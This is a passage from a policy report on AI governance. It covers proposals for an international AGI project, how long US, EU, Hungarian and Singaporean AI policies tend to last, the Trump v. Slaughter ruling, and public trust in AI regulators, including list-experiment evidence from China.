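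The United States' dependence on its allies may protect the project better than any clause in the treaty. It needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, but in 1964 it didn't need its allies in any comparable way. This protection would disappear if the United States built its own chip industry or bought enough chips to develop AGI alone.

### Whether sharing would entrench the leader

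A project meant to restrain the United States might make it stronger. MacAskill himself writes that the project would let the country "entrench its dominance" through a monopoly it largely controls. American allies would give up their own frontier AI, help pay for the US-led project and stop supplying countries that refused the rules.

He replies that Washington would not join on worse terms, and that the likely alternative is American control with no foreign votes at all. For Canada or Japan, a veto shared with other founders is better than nothing. This argument is weaker for a country that could otherwise have built a serious competitor, or for anyone who thinks several competing projects are safer than one. He also assumes that the United States would otherwise win. If its lead is only a few months, as Graylin estimates, the allies may have more bargaining power than a 15% share suggests.

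### Rivalry between the United States and China

In 2026 Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued that binding international agreements on AI are difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to confidential model weights and training methods. International bodies have little power to enforce rules, and those that work by consensus tend to agree only to what the least willing member will accept. Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis.

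MacAskill's plan avoids part of this problem by starting without China, but it does not avoid the weakening of American alliances. Chatham House also points to the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization and climate agreements, and describes cooperation with Europe as increasingly an exchange of economic benefits rather than a partnership based on democratic principles. Self-interest need not prevent an agreement, since Intelsat also began for self-interested reasons, but members that join for economic advantage may leave once they no longer benefit.

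Relations between the two rivals have improved slightly since Chatham House made its case. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

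These talks show that the two governments can discuss the danger, but that is far short of letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Leaving China out also carries a risk, as the example of the three keepers shows. The nine proposed founders are all American allies, so news of a Chinese breakthrough could push them all towards the same reckless decision. China would be less likely to fail at the same time and for the same reason, but it would also be the most likely member to refuse everything else.

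## Whether AI policy survives a change of government

All four answers about whom to rely on require at least one government to keep its rules. Bostrom's investors need a host country that leaves their company alone, and MacAskill's plan requires the American government to keep honouring the treaty after an election. The United States is the best test so far because most of the leading developers are there and the presidency changed hands less than fifteen months after the government first set broad rules for frontier AI.

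### The American record since 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department also set up a small centre to test new models. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025.

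The revocation left much of the order's work in place. Agencies had already finished many of the one-off tasks Biden gave them, and the testing centre survived under a new name. In April 2025 Trump's budget office rewrote the rules for agencies' own use of AI but still required them to appoint a chief AI officer and take extra care with high-risk uses. Orders can also outlive a change of party. Biden left in force an order promoting AI research that Trump had signed in 2019.

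Policy on chip exports has changed more often. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Trump's officials announced in May that they would not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply. The other reversals all happened under Trump. In April 2025 his administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier limits. In July it agreed to allow the sales, in August it asked for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200. The core of the policy survived these changes. Biden first restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Nvidia's best chips were still off limits when Trump approved the H200.

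On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list might lose some federal broadband money. Congress had earlier declined to block such laws itself, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

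Trump had mostly kept the federal government out of AI development until 2 June 2026, when he signed an order asking companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier proposal for an AI safety order. That proposal was partly a response to Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous to release publicly.

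Officials went well beyond a voluntary review before it had started. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, the White House put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which stopped the company from releasing them. It also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. By the end of June it had lifted some of the controls on one Anthropic model but was still blocking another, without explaining why. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", and a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies asked for a formal process.

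In early August the administration finished its framework for the voluntary tests. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the White House had still not published it. If the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether companies follow it, and they might not notice if the government dropped it.

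In September Trump signed an order on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, and agreed a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, notes that his administration has not said how it will monitor them. In the same report, two former officials said that staff at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned a few months later. It had also stopped publishing its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

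Critics of the new arrangement fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, since a president who takes an interest in a testing centre has more reason both to fund it and to care what it finds.

| Date | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's AI safety order revoked | New president |
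| May 2025 | Biden's worldwide limits on chip sales dropped | New president |
| April to December 2025 | H20 sales to China restricted, then allowed, then H200 sales approved | Same president |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Same president |
| June 2026 | Voluntary review of new models, then export controls on some of them | Same president |
| August 2026 | Testing framework finished but not published | Same president |
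| September 2026 | "Super intelligence" order and voluntary accord | Same president |
| November 2026 | Testing staff reportedly answering to the White House | Same president |

Only the first two changes followed from the election. Some of the later ones added to existing policy instead of reversing it, but the shift from a hands-off approach to blocking releases was at least as large as the revocation of Biden's order. The risk to American AI policy is therefore spread across the term. In the earlier example, the risk was concentrated just after elections, and the commitment had a 28% chance of lasting 20 years. If the annual risk in the other three years of each term were 15% instead of 1%, that chance would be about 3%.

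Trump's supporters can say that he was right to change course because much more powerful models had appeared. That is a good defence of the change, but it does less to reassure companies that had planned around the earlier policy, or an ally deciding whether to rely on the new one.

### How long orders, programmes and laws last

The American record on AI policy covers only three years, but political scientists have studied other policies over much longer periods. They use survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates the risk of death at each age, to estimate the risk that an order, programme or law will end.

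In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower examined American executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order when their politics were far from those of the president who issued it. Biden's AI order fits this pattern, since his successor had very different views and revoked it on his first day in office.

Spending programmes are also less permanent than people often assume. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in the party balance of Congress strongly affected whether a programme survived and how much money it received. A programme was at greater risk when members of the other party replaced those who had created it.

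In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long major American laws passed between 1954 and 2002 lasted before Congress significantly amended them. Political conditions, both when a law passed and afterward, helped explain how soon Congress amended it. Because an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, the results do not show how often Congress abandoned a law's purpose.

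Even constitutions are often short-lived. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) found that national constitutions written since 1789 had a median lifespan of 19 years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 3.6%, and a constitution would have a 48% chance of lasting 20 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if a wide range of groups had a stake in them, if they were detailed, and if they were reasonably easy to amend. The last finding matters for AI because critics of a rule that can't be amended may have no option except to abolish it.

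These studies cannot show how much longer a particular AI policy would last in a stronger legal form. Presidents often use orders because they lack the votes for a law, so orders include many policies that the other party already opposes. Laws need broader support to pass, and that support also protects them later. If Congress had passed Biden's order as a law by one vote, that law would probably have been harder to remove than an order but easier than the average law.

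The same reasoning gives some hope for AI policy, because the American parties do not yet disagree about AI as consistently as they do about taxes or abortion. Republican senators voted almost unanimously to leave states free to regulate it, and Trump eventually adopted a form of the pre-release testing he had rejected in 2025. Policies with support in both parties are the most likely to survive an election. But the parties could quickly divide over AI if voters came to see AI safety as one party's cause.

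### Which legal forms resist reversal

A policy is harder to reverse when more people have to agree to the reversal.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, in a day | Biden's 2023 order |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment and with reasons that satisfy a court | Biden's limits on chip sales, which were exempt from the usual procedure |
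| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | No general law on frontier AI safety yet |
| State law | The state's own legislature, Congress or a court | SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York |

Agency rules are hard to undo largely because an agency must normally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue one. It has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had acted unlawfully when it scrapped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without giving adequate reasons. This protection did little for AI policy after Biden left office, because his Commerce Department never finalized a rule it proposed in September 2024 that would have made developers report regularly on their largest models. Export control rules are exempt from most of these procedures,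 which helps explain why American chip policy could change so many times in one year.

A statute is more likely than an executive order to survive a change of president, because Congress must agree to reverse it. As a rough calculation, if each of five presidential elections over twenty years has a 50% chance of producing a president who wants to reverse a certain policy, an executive order has only about a 3% chance of surviving all five. If Congress agrees to a reversal in a quarter of the cases where the president wants one, a statute has a 12.5% risk of reversal per term and about a 51% chance of surviving all five. If Congress agrees half the time, perhaps because voters tend to elect a president and a Congress of the same party, the statute's chance falls to about 24%.

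A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told officials not to enforce it and extended the delay several times, until a deal to transfer the American business closed in January 2026. A president could do the same to an AI safety law that relied on federal officials to block dangerous models.

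State laws do not depend on federal officials. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about such risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Agreed changes to the act brought it closer to California's law.

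Trump's order could not repeal either law. The federal government can override them only through a federal statute or a court ruling that they conflict with the Constitution or existing federal law. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding might still discourage other states from passing similar laws. States also revise their own laws. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but in August 2025 its legislature and the governor who had signed the law postponed its start from February to June 2026. California, where SB 53 is law, will have a new governor in January 2027 because term limits kept Newsom from running again.

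These state laws probably have a better chance of lasting than anything the federal government has done on AI safety, but they require less. A company that publishes its framework and reports its incidents can comply with SB 53 while building a model that many people consider too dangerous. Disclosure rules find lasting support more easily than rules that could stop a company from selling its best product.

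### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Reeves ranks independent institutions above every other way for a government to bind itself. In June 2026, the Supreme Court largely took that option away from Congress.

The US Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of these faults. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the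 commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He also argued that officials free of the president often become more obedient to Congress rather than independent. This reasoning may appeal to people who want elected leaders to steer AI. If voters chose a president who promised to regulate AI strictly, holdovers from the previous administration could no longer obstruct the new policy, but the next president could reverse it just as easily. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

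The decision covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of commissions without cause. The main exception is the Federal Reserve. On the same day, the justices upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the vote was five to four and that Lisa Cook, whom Trump tried to fire, can stay while lower courts hear her case.

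A new AI regulator would lack the Federal Reserve's history, so Congress could hardly protect its leaders from dismissal by copying the Fed. The Supreme Court treats making binding rules for companies, judging violations and suing in the government's name as executive power. An agency that could block a dangerous model would almost certainly have executive power, and the president could fire its leaders at will. An agency that only tested models and published the results might qualify for protection, since the Court left some room for bodies without executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between an independent regulator and one that can make companies obey.

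According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still take powers back from an agency, require a minimum number of members to be present before the agency acts, or require a supermajority vote. Many commissions have three members from the president's party and two from the other, so a rule requiring four votes would force the majority to win over at least one member of the other party.

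The effect would depend on what happened when the agency could not act. Suppose the president fired both opposition members and left their seats empty, so that the remaining three could never reach the four votes needed to act. If developers needed the agency's approval to release a model, the firings would stop all releases, which would give the president a reason to fill the seats. If developers could release anything the agency had not forbidden, the firings would remove the safeguard. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto any law that reduced his new power over the agencies, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to pass one.

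### Delay in the European Union

The European Union put its main AI rules in a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few uses, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour, began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The largest group of duties, for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, was due to start in August 2026.

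In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed in 2026 to move the start to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, they moved it from August 2027 to August 2028. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the postponement, so no change of regime, or even of Commission president, explains the delay.

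Officials said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Critics blamed the delay on lobbying by technology companies and pressure from Washington. Both explanations are plausible, and they may be connected. A company that expects a delay has little reason to prepare, and its lack of preparation becomes an argument for the delay. The builders in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example behaved the same way. Companies that had paid to be ready by August 2026 also learned that waiting would have been cheaper, which will make the next European deadline less believable.

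The statute still gave more protection than an American executive order would have, since Biden's order lost its legal force in one day. The Commission could not postpone the duties on its own, and the process took months and happened largely in public. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, began on time. European AI policy has kept its overall design since 2024, although some of its deadlines have been postponed.

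### Hungary and Singapore

Policy can also lose momentum when the same government keeps changing who is in charge of it. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) compares the two countries, which had both published national AI strategies by 2020.

Hungary's AI strategy lost its ministry and its minister while the same prime minister, Viktor Orbán, stayed in office. The strategy was to run until 2030 under the Ministry for Innovation and Technology and its minister, László Palkovics. In 2022 the government replaced that ministry with a new one, which lasted about six months. Palkovics resigned, and several ministries divided up his responsibilities for AI. He returned in February 2025 as a commissioner for AI, reporting directly to the prime minister. By then the government had published no review of the strategy, though it was supposed to review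 it every two years, and the website promoting the strategy had passed to a gambling company, which kept the old design and logos.

Singapore also reorganised its ministries, but the same minister, Josephine Teo, remained responsible for AI throughout. The country published its first strategy in 2019 and a second in December 2023, which built on the results of the first. Lawrence Wong launched the second strategy as deputy prime minister and became prime minister five months later, so he inherited a policy he had helped to introduce.

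Ferenczy thinks that turnover probably slowed Hungary's progress, but the evidence for this is thin. Tibor Gulyás, an adviser to Palkovics, denied in an interview that dividing up the work had weakened it. He blamed the war in Ukraine and the 2022 energy crisis, which took officials' attention and money away from AI. Hungary also met some targets. It had a supercomputer of the promised power running by the end of 2022 and published the funding for a start-up centre six months early. The study examined 22 of the strategy's 71 goals and did not similarly check what Singapore delivered. Singapore's income per person is also almost four times Hungary's, which makes it easier to keep any programme going.

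Ferenczy warned that the 2026 election might change Hungary's priorities again and recommended that the parties agree in advance to keep the commissioner's role. Orbán lost that election, and Péter Magyar took office as prime minister in May. Magyar moved quickly against some of the old government's institutions. Pester Lloyd's *Behördenumbau und Ermittlungen gegen ehemalige Regierungsspitzen* (2026) describes plans to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created, and the dismissal of the head of another oversight body.

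AI remained a priority under Hungary's new government. In July it announced a €500 million AI programme and joined an EU scheme for very large AI computing centres (Gergely, *A magyar kormány a mesterséges intelligencia felé fordult*, 2026). Magyar now has a minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, and the two discussed the opportunities in AI in September (Portfolio.hu, *Ez most a prioritás Tanács Zoltán szerint*, 2026). Nearly every government wants the economic benefits of AI, so a change of party is unlikely to end that kind of spending. Rules that slow AI down have fewer natural supporters, and Hungary's experience gives little reason to expect them to survive a change of government.

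### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, halfway through Trump's term. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*).

The new majorities can hold committee hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, for example to obtain the unpublished testing framework or to find out why the testing centre stopped releasing its reports. Members of Congress had already begun asking about the reports in August. The Senate can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. Either house can also block a federal law that would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the greatest immediate effect of the election may be to protect state AI laws.

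Almost any new binding measure needs Trump's signature, including a law requiring safety tests before release, a permanent legal basis for the testing centre, or a rule forcing it to publish its findings. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

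Spending bills give Congress more leverage, because the president needs them too. Democrats could insist on more than $10 million for the testing centre as part of a larger agreement. The centre would then need similar agreements in later years, since Congress usually sets such budgets annually.

Research on federal programmes suggests that a law one party passes alone is in danger as soon as the other party returns to power. Some Democrats may prefer to wait until 2029, when a president of their own party might sign a stronger bill, but that law would face this danger if it passed without Republican votes. A weaker law with Trump's signature and Republican votes would start with supporters in both parties.

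## How far the public trusts governments and companies with AI

Most Democrats and Republicans want more regulation of AI, but most Americans have little confidence that their government will regulate it effectively. In early October 2026, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eight months earlier, 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). These findings are compatible, since people may distrust a regulator because it does too little.

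### Products, companies, regulators and governments

Reports about "trust in AI" often combine trust in AI products, in the companies behind them, in the government as a regulator of AI, and in government generally. Someone might rely on a chatbot for recipes but not trust its developer with personal data, or trust the tax office but doubt that any official understands AI.

The polling company Ipsos (2025) asked about the first three in one survey of 23,216 adults under 75, interviewed online in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Respondents said whether they agreed that they trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and trusted their own government "to regulate AI responsibly". The table shows how many agreed.

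| Country | AI will not show bias | Companies will protect data | Government will regulate responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Singapore | 70% | 64% | 81% |
| Hungary | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| Germany | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| United States | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| Sweden | 28% | 29% | 46% |
| Average of 30 countries | 54% | 48% | 54% |

Sweden came last on the first two statements, but Swedes trusted their government to regulate AI considerably more than Hungarians did. An analyst who used trust in AI products to estimate trust in regulators would rank these two countries in the wrong order.

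The question about companies covers any company that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so the answers do not show how far people trust the few that develop frontier models. Protecting personal data is also a much smaller task than deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Trust in one's own government

The best-known result from that survey is that Americans trust their government less on AI than people in any of the other 29 countries trust theirs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a Stanford University institute's annual review of AI, lists this among the main findings of its public opinion chapter.

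Pew, a research organisation in Washington, asked a similar question in 25 countries in 2025. According to IT-Online, it surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, and 3,605 Americans in the last week of March. Pew asked how much they trusted several countries and organisations, including their own country, "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", with the options a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country, close to the Ipsos average of 54%.

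The two surveys have similar overall figures but rank countries very differently. The next table compares the Ipsos results with those in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), ranking only the 21 countries in both.

| Country | Ipsos | Rank | Pew | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76% | 1st | 74% | 2nd |
| Mexico | 67% | 2nd | 50% | 15th |
| Argentina | 61% | Joint 4th | 33% | 21st |
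| Germany | 49% | 9th | 70% | 3rd |
| Canada | 40% | 17th | 64% | Joint 6th |
| United States | 31% | 21st | 44% | 17th |

Across all 21 countries, the rank correlation between the Pew and Ipsos results is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Argentina drops from near the top to the bottom, and the United States is no longer last. Timing cannot explain the American difference, because Pew interviewed people during the two weeks when Ipsos was also interviewing.

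The samples probably explain part of the gap in poorer countries. Ipsos interviewed only people online, while Pew aimed to represent all adults. Stanford HAI warns, about a different online survey, that such samples can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. If Argentines and Mexicans like these are more hopeful about AI, they may also trust its regulators more. In 19 of the 25 countries Poushter and colleagues studied, people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their own country to regulate it.

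But nearly all Germans and Canadians are online, so their answers to the two surveys probably differ for another reason. Ipsos asked about "the government", while Pew named the country. A Canadian who disliked the cabinet might still trust Canada's courts and civil servants. The surveys also used different adverbs, "responsibly" and "effectively", and a government can regulate effectively for a purpose that a respondent considers irresponsible. No experiment has separated these explanations, so the claim that Americans trust their government least on AI should always be accompanied by the Ipsos wording.

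### The United States, the European Union and China

Public trust in foreign regulators matters to any plan in which one country leads and others follow its rules. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the median share of people who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

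The ranking varies by country. More people trusted China than the United States in Mexico (38% against 24%), Indonesia (64% against 54%), South Africa (57% against 50%) and Turkey (32% against 23%). In Nigeria, 79% trusted each of the two, but only 46% trusted their own country. In Japan, 7% trusted China.

Pew surveyed seven of the eight allies that MacAskill would invite to found an American-led AGI project. South Korea was the only one where most people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The share was 41% in Japan, 37% in Britain, 35% in the Netherlands, 33% in both Canada and Germany, and 30% in Australia. Their governments could still join, but they would have to defend the decision to sceptical voters.

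Many respondents probably judged a country's AI regulation by their general feelings about the country, not by what they knew of its rules. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15% on the left. American AI regulation had barely begun, so differences in what people knew about it are unlikely to explain these gaps.

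In India, 89% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey, and 71% had a lot of trust. But only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI, while 35% had heard nothing at all and 19% did not know or did not answer. Much of that trust must come from people with little idea what their government would be regulating. Their trust may be sincere and could still help the government, but it is not a judgement of Indian AI policy.

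### What Americans said in 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults about trust and AI from 17 to 23 February 2026. The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans on the same topic in October, as Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*. AP-NORC's survey of 1,036 adults, conducted between 29 July and 10 August, covered information from the government on all kinds of subjects and had a margin of error of 4.1 points (*State of the Facts 2026*, 2026).

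| What people judged | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | YouGov, February | 58% trust it little or not at all |
| Companies, on developing and using AI responsibly | Pew, February | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Government, on regulating AI effectively | Pew, February | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Big technology companies, on data centres | USC, October | 71% have no trust at all |
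| National government, on data centres | USC, October | 59% have no trust at all |
| Information from government agencies | AP-NORC, July and August | Less than half trust it |

Pew found more distrust of the government than of companies, while USC found the opposite. USC asked whether each would do what was best for society in developing data centres, which is mainly a question about motives. Pew's question about the government was mainly about competence. Americans may think the government has slightly better motives than the companies but is less competent. Pew's figures also include people with some doubts, while USC's include only those with no trust at all. Data centres are also a local issue, and someone angry about an electricity bill might answer differently if asked about dangerous models.

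Trust in AI products is also separate from trust in governments and companies. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI, although 58% trusted it little or not at all. People evidently use products they do not trust, so growing use of AI is poor evidence of growing trust.

Neither political party has won much confidence on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. The gap between the parties is within the margin of error of 2.9 points. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 67% disapproved (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*,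 2026).

The progressive polling group Navigator Research surveyed Americans from 1 to 5 October. Its report, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), also describes a small Democratic lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. The Democrats won both houses of Congress a month later, but these polls give little reason to think that voters chose them for their AI policy.

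### Whom Americans would choose as regulator

Navigator also asked people to pick the three institutions they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves medicines, got 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, got 21% each, while 17% trusted none of the options.

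This ranking depends on which institutions a survey lists. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found no consensus when it asked who should monitor AI safety. A federal agency like the medicines regulator came first with 23%, ahead of a coalition of AI industry leaders with 18%, and 20% were unsure. This question also differs from asking whom people trust, because a voter may think a public agency has the right to do the job but trust professors to do it better.

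Polls that use different wording do find support for independent oversight. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies in September 2026. It is less clear what people would accept in practice. Experts cannot block a model unless a law gives them that power, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably fire any who used it. The president can also fire the head of the medicines regulator at will. Pollsters have not asked Americans whether they would still trust independent experts if a president they disliked could replace them.

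### Disputed figures from China

Chinese citizens report some of the highest trust in government in the world. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), by Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel of Harvard University, found that 95.5% of the people interviewed in 2016 were satisfied with the central government. The main international surveys have no comparable figure for AI. Pew did not survey China in 2025, and the AI Index leaves China out of its chart on trust in government regulation, although it reports Chinese answers to other Ipsos questions. People who say the Chinese trust their government to regulate AI are usually inferring it from general support for the government.

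Those who accept the high figures point to decades of rising incomes. They also note that people in the Harvard surveys rated local governments much lower than Beijing, so respondents were evidently willing to criticise some officials. Sceptics answer that this is the safest criticism, because Beijing itself often blames local officials. Respondents who fear that an interviewer might pass on their answers also have a reason to praise the central leadership.

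A list experiment can test for this fear. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. The first sees four harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week", and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the central government". Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive statement.

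Suppose the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.8. The difference of 0.7 implies that 70% of people support the government. If 95% say they do when asked directly, then about 25% of people are hiding their real view, which is most of the 30% who don't support the government.

For *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four list experiments in an online survey in China, using common measures of support for a regime. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower on all four than when people answered directly. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

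Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found similar gaps in two surveys from 2020, which they reported in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime. They advise researchers to stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

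### How reliable list experiments are

List experiments are imprecise. In the invented example, if each group has 1,000 people and their counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045, which gives a 95% range of roughly 61% to 79%. A direct question to 1,000 people would give a range of about 94% to 96%. A list experiment would need about 40 times as many people per group to match that precision. A gap of 25 points is still too large to be due to chance at this sample size, but comparisons between smaller groups, such as young urban women and older rural men, are much less certain.

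Careless answers are a more serious problem. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so the method puts their support for the government at 50%, whatever they believe. If true support were 95% and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the method would show 86%, and researchers might attribute the nine-point difference to fear. But more than half of respondents would have to answer at random to lower the result from 95% to 70%, so carelessness alone probably does not explain the Chinese gaps.

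In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used list experiments to measure Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia. They found less support than in direct polls but cautioned that the method itself can push estimates down. Researchers can check for this by adding a harmless statement whose true level of agreement they already know. If the estimate for that statement is also too low, part of the gap between the list experiments and direct polls is artificial.

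Other errors would make Chinese support for the government look too high. Someone who opposes the government and agrees with none of the harmless statements would have to answer zero, which reveals their opposition, so they may answer one instead. People may also doubt that an online survey is anonymous. Carter, Carter and Schick therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit on support. But careless answers make support look too low, so it is safer to say that direct questions overstate support by an uncertain but probably large amount.

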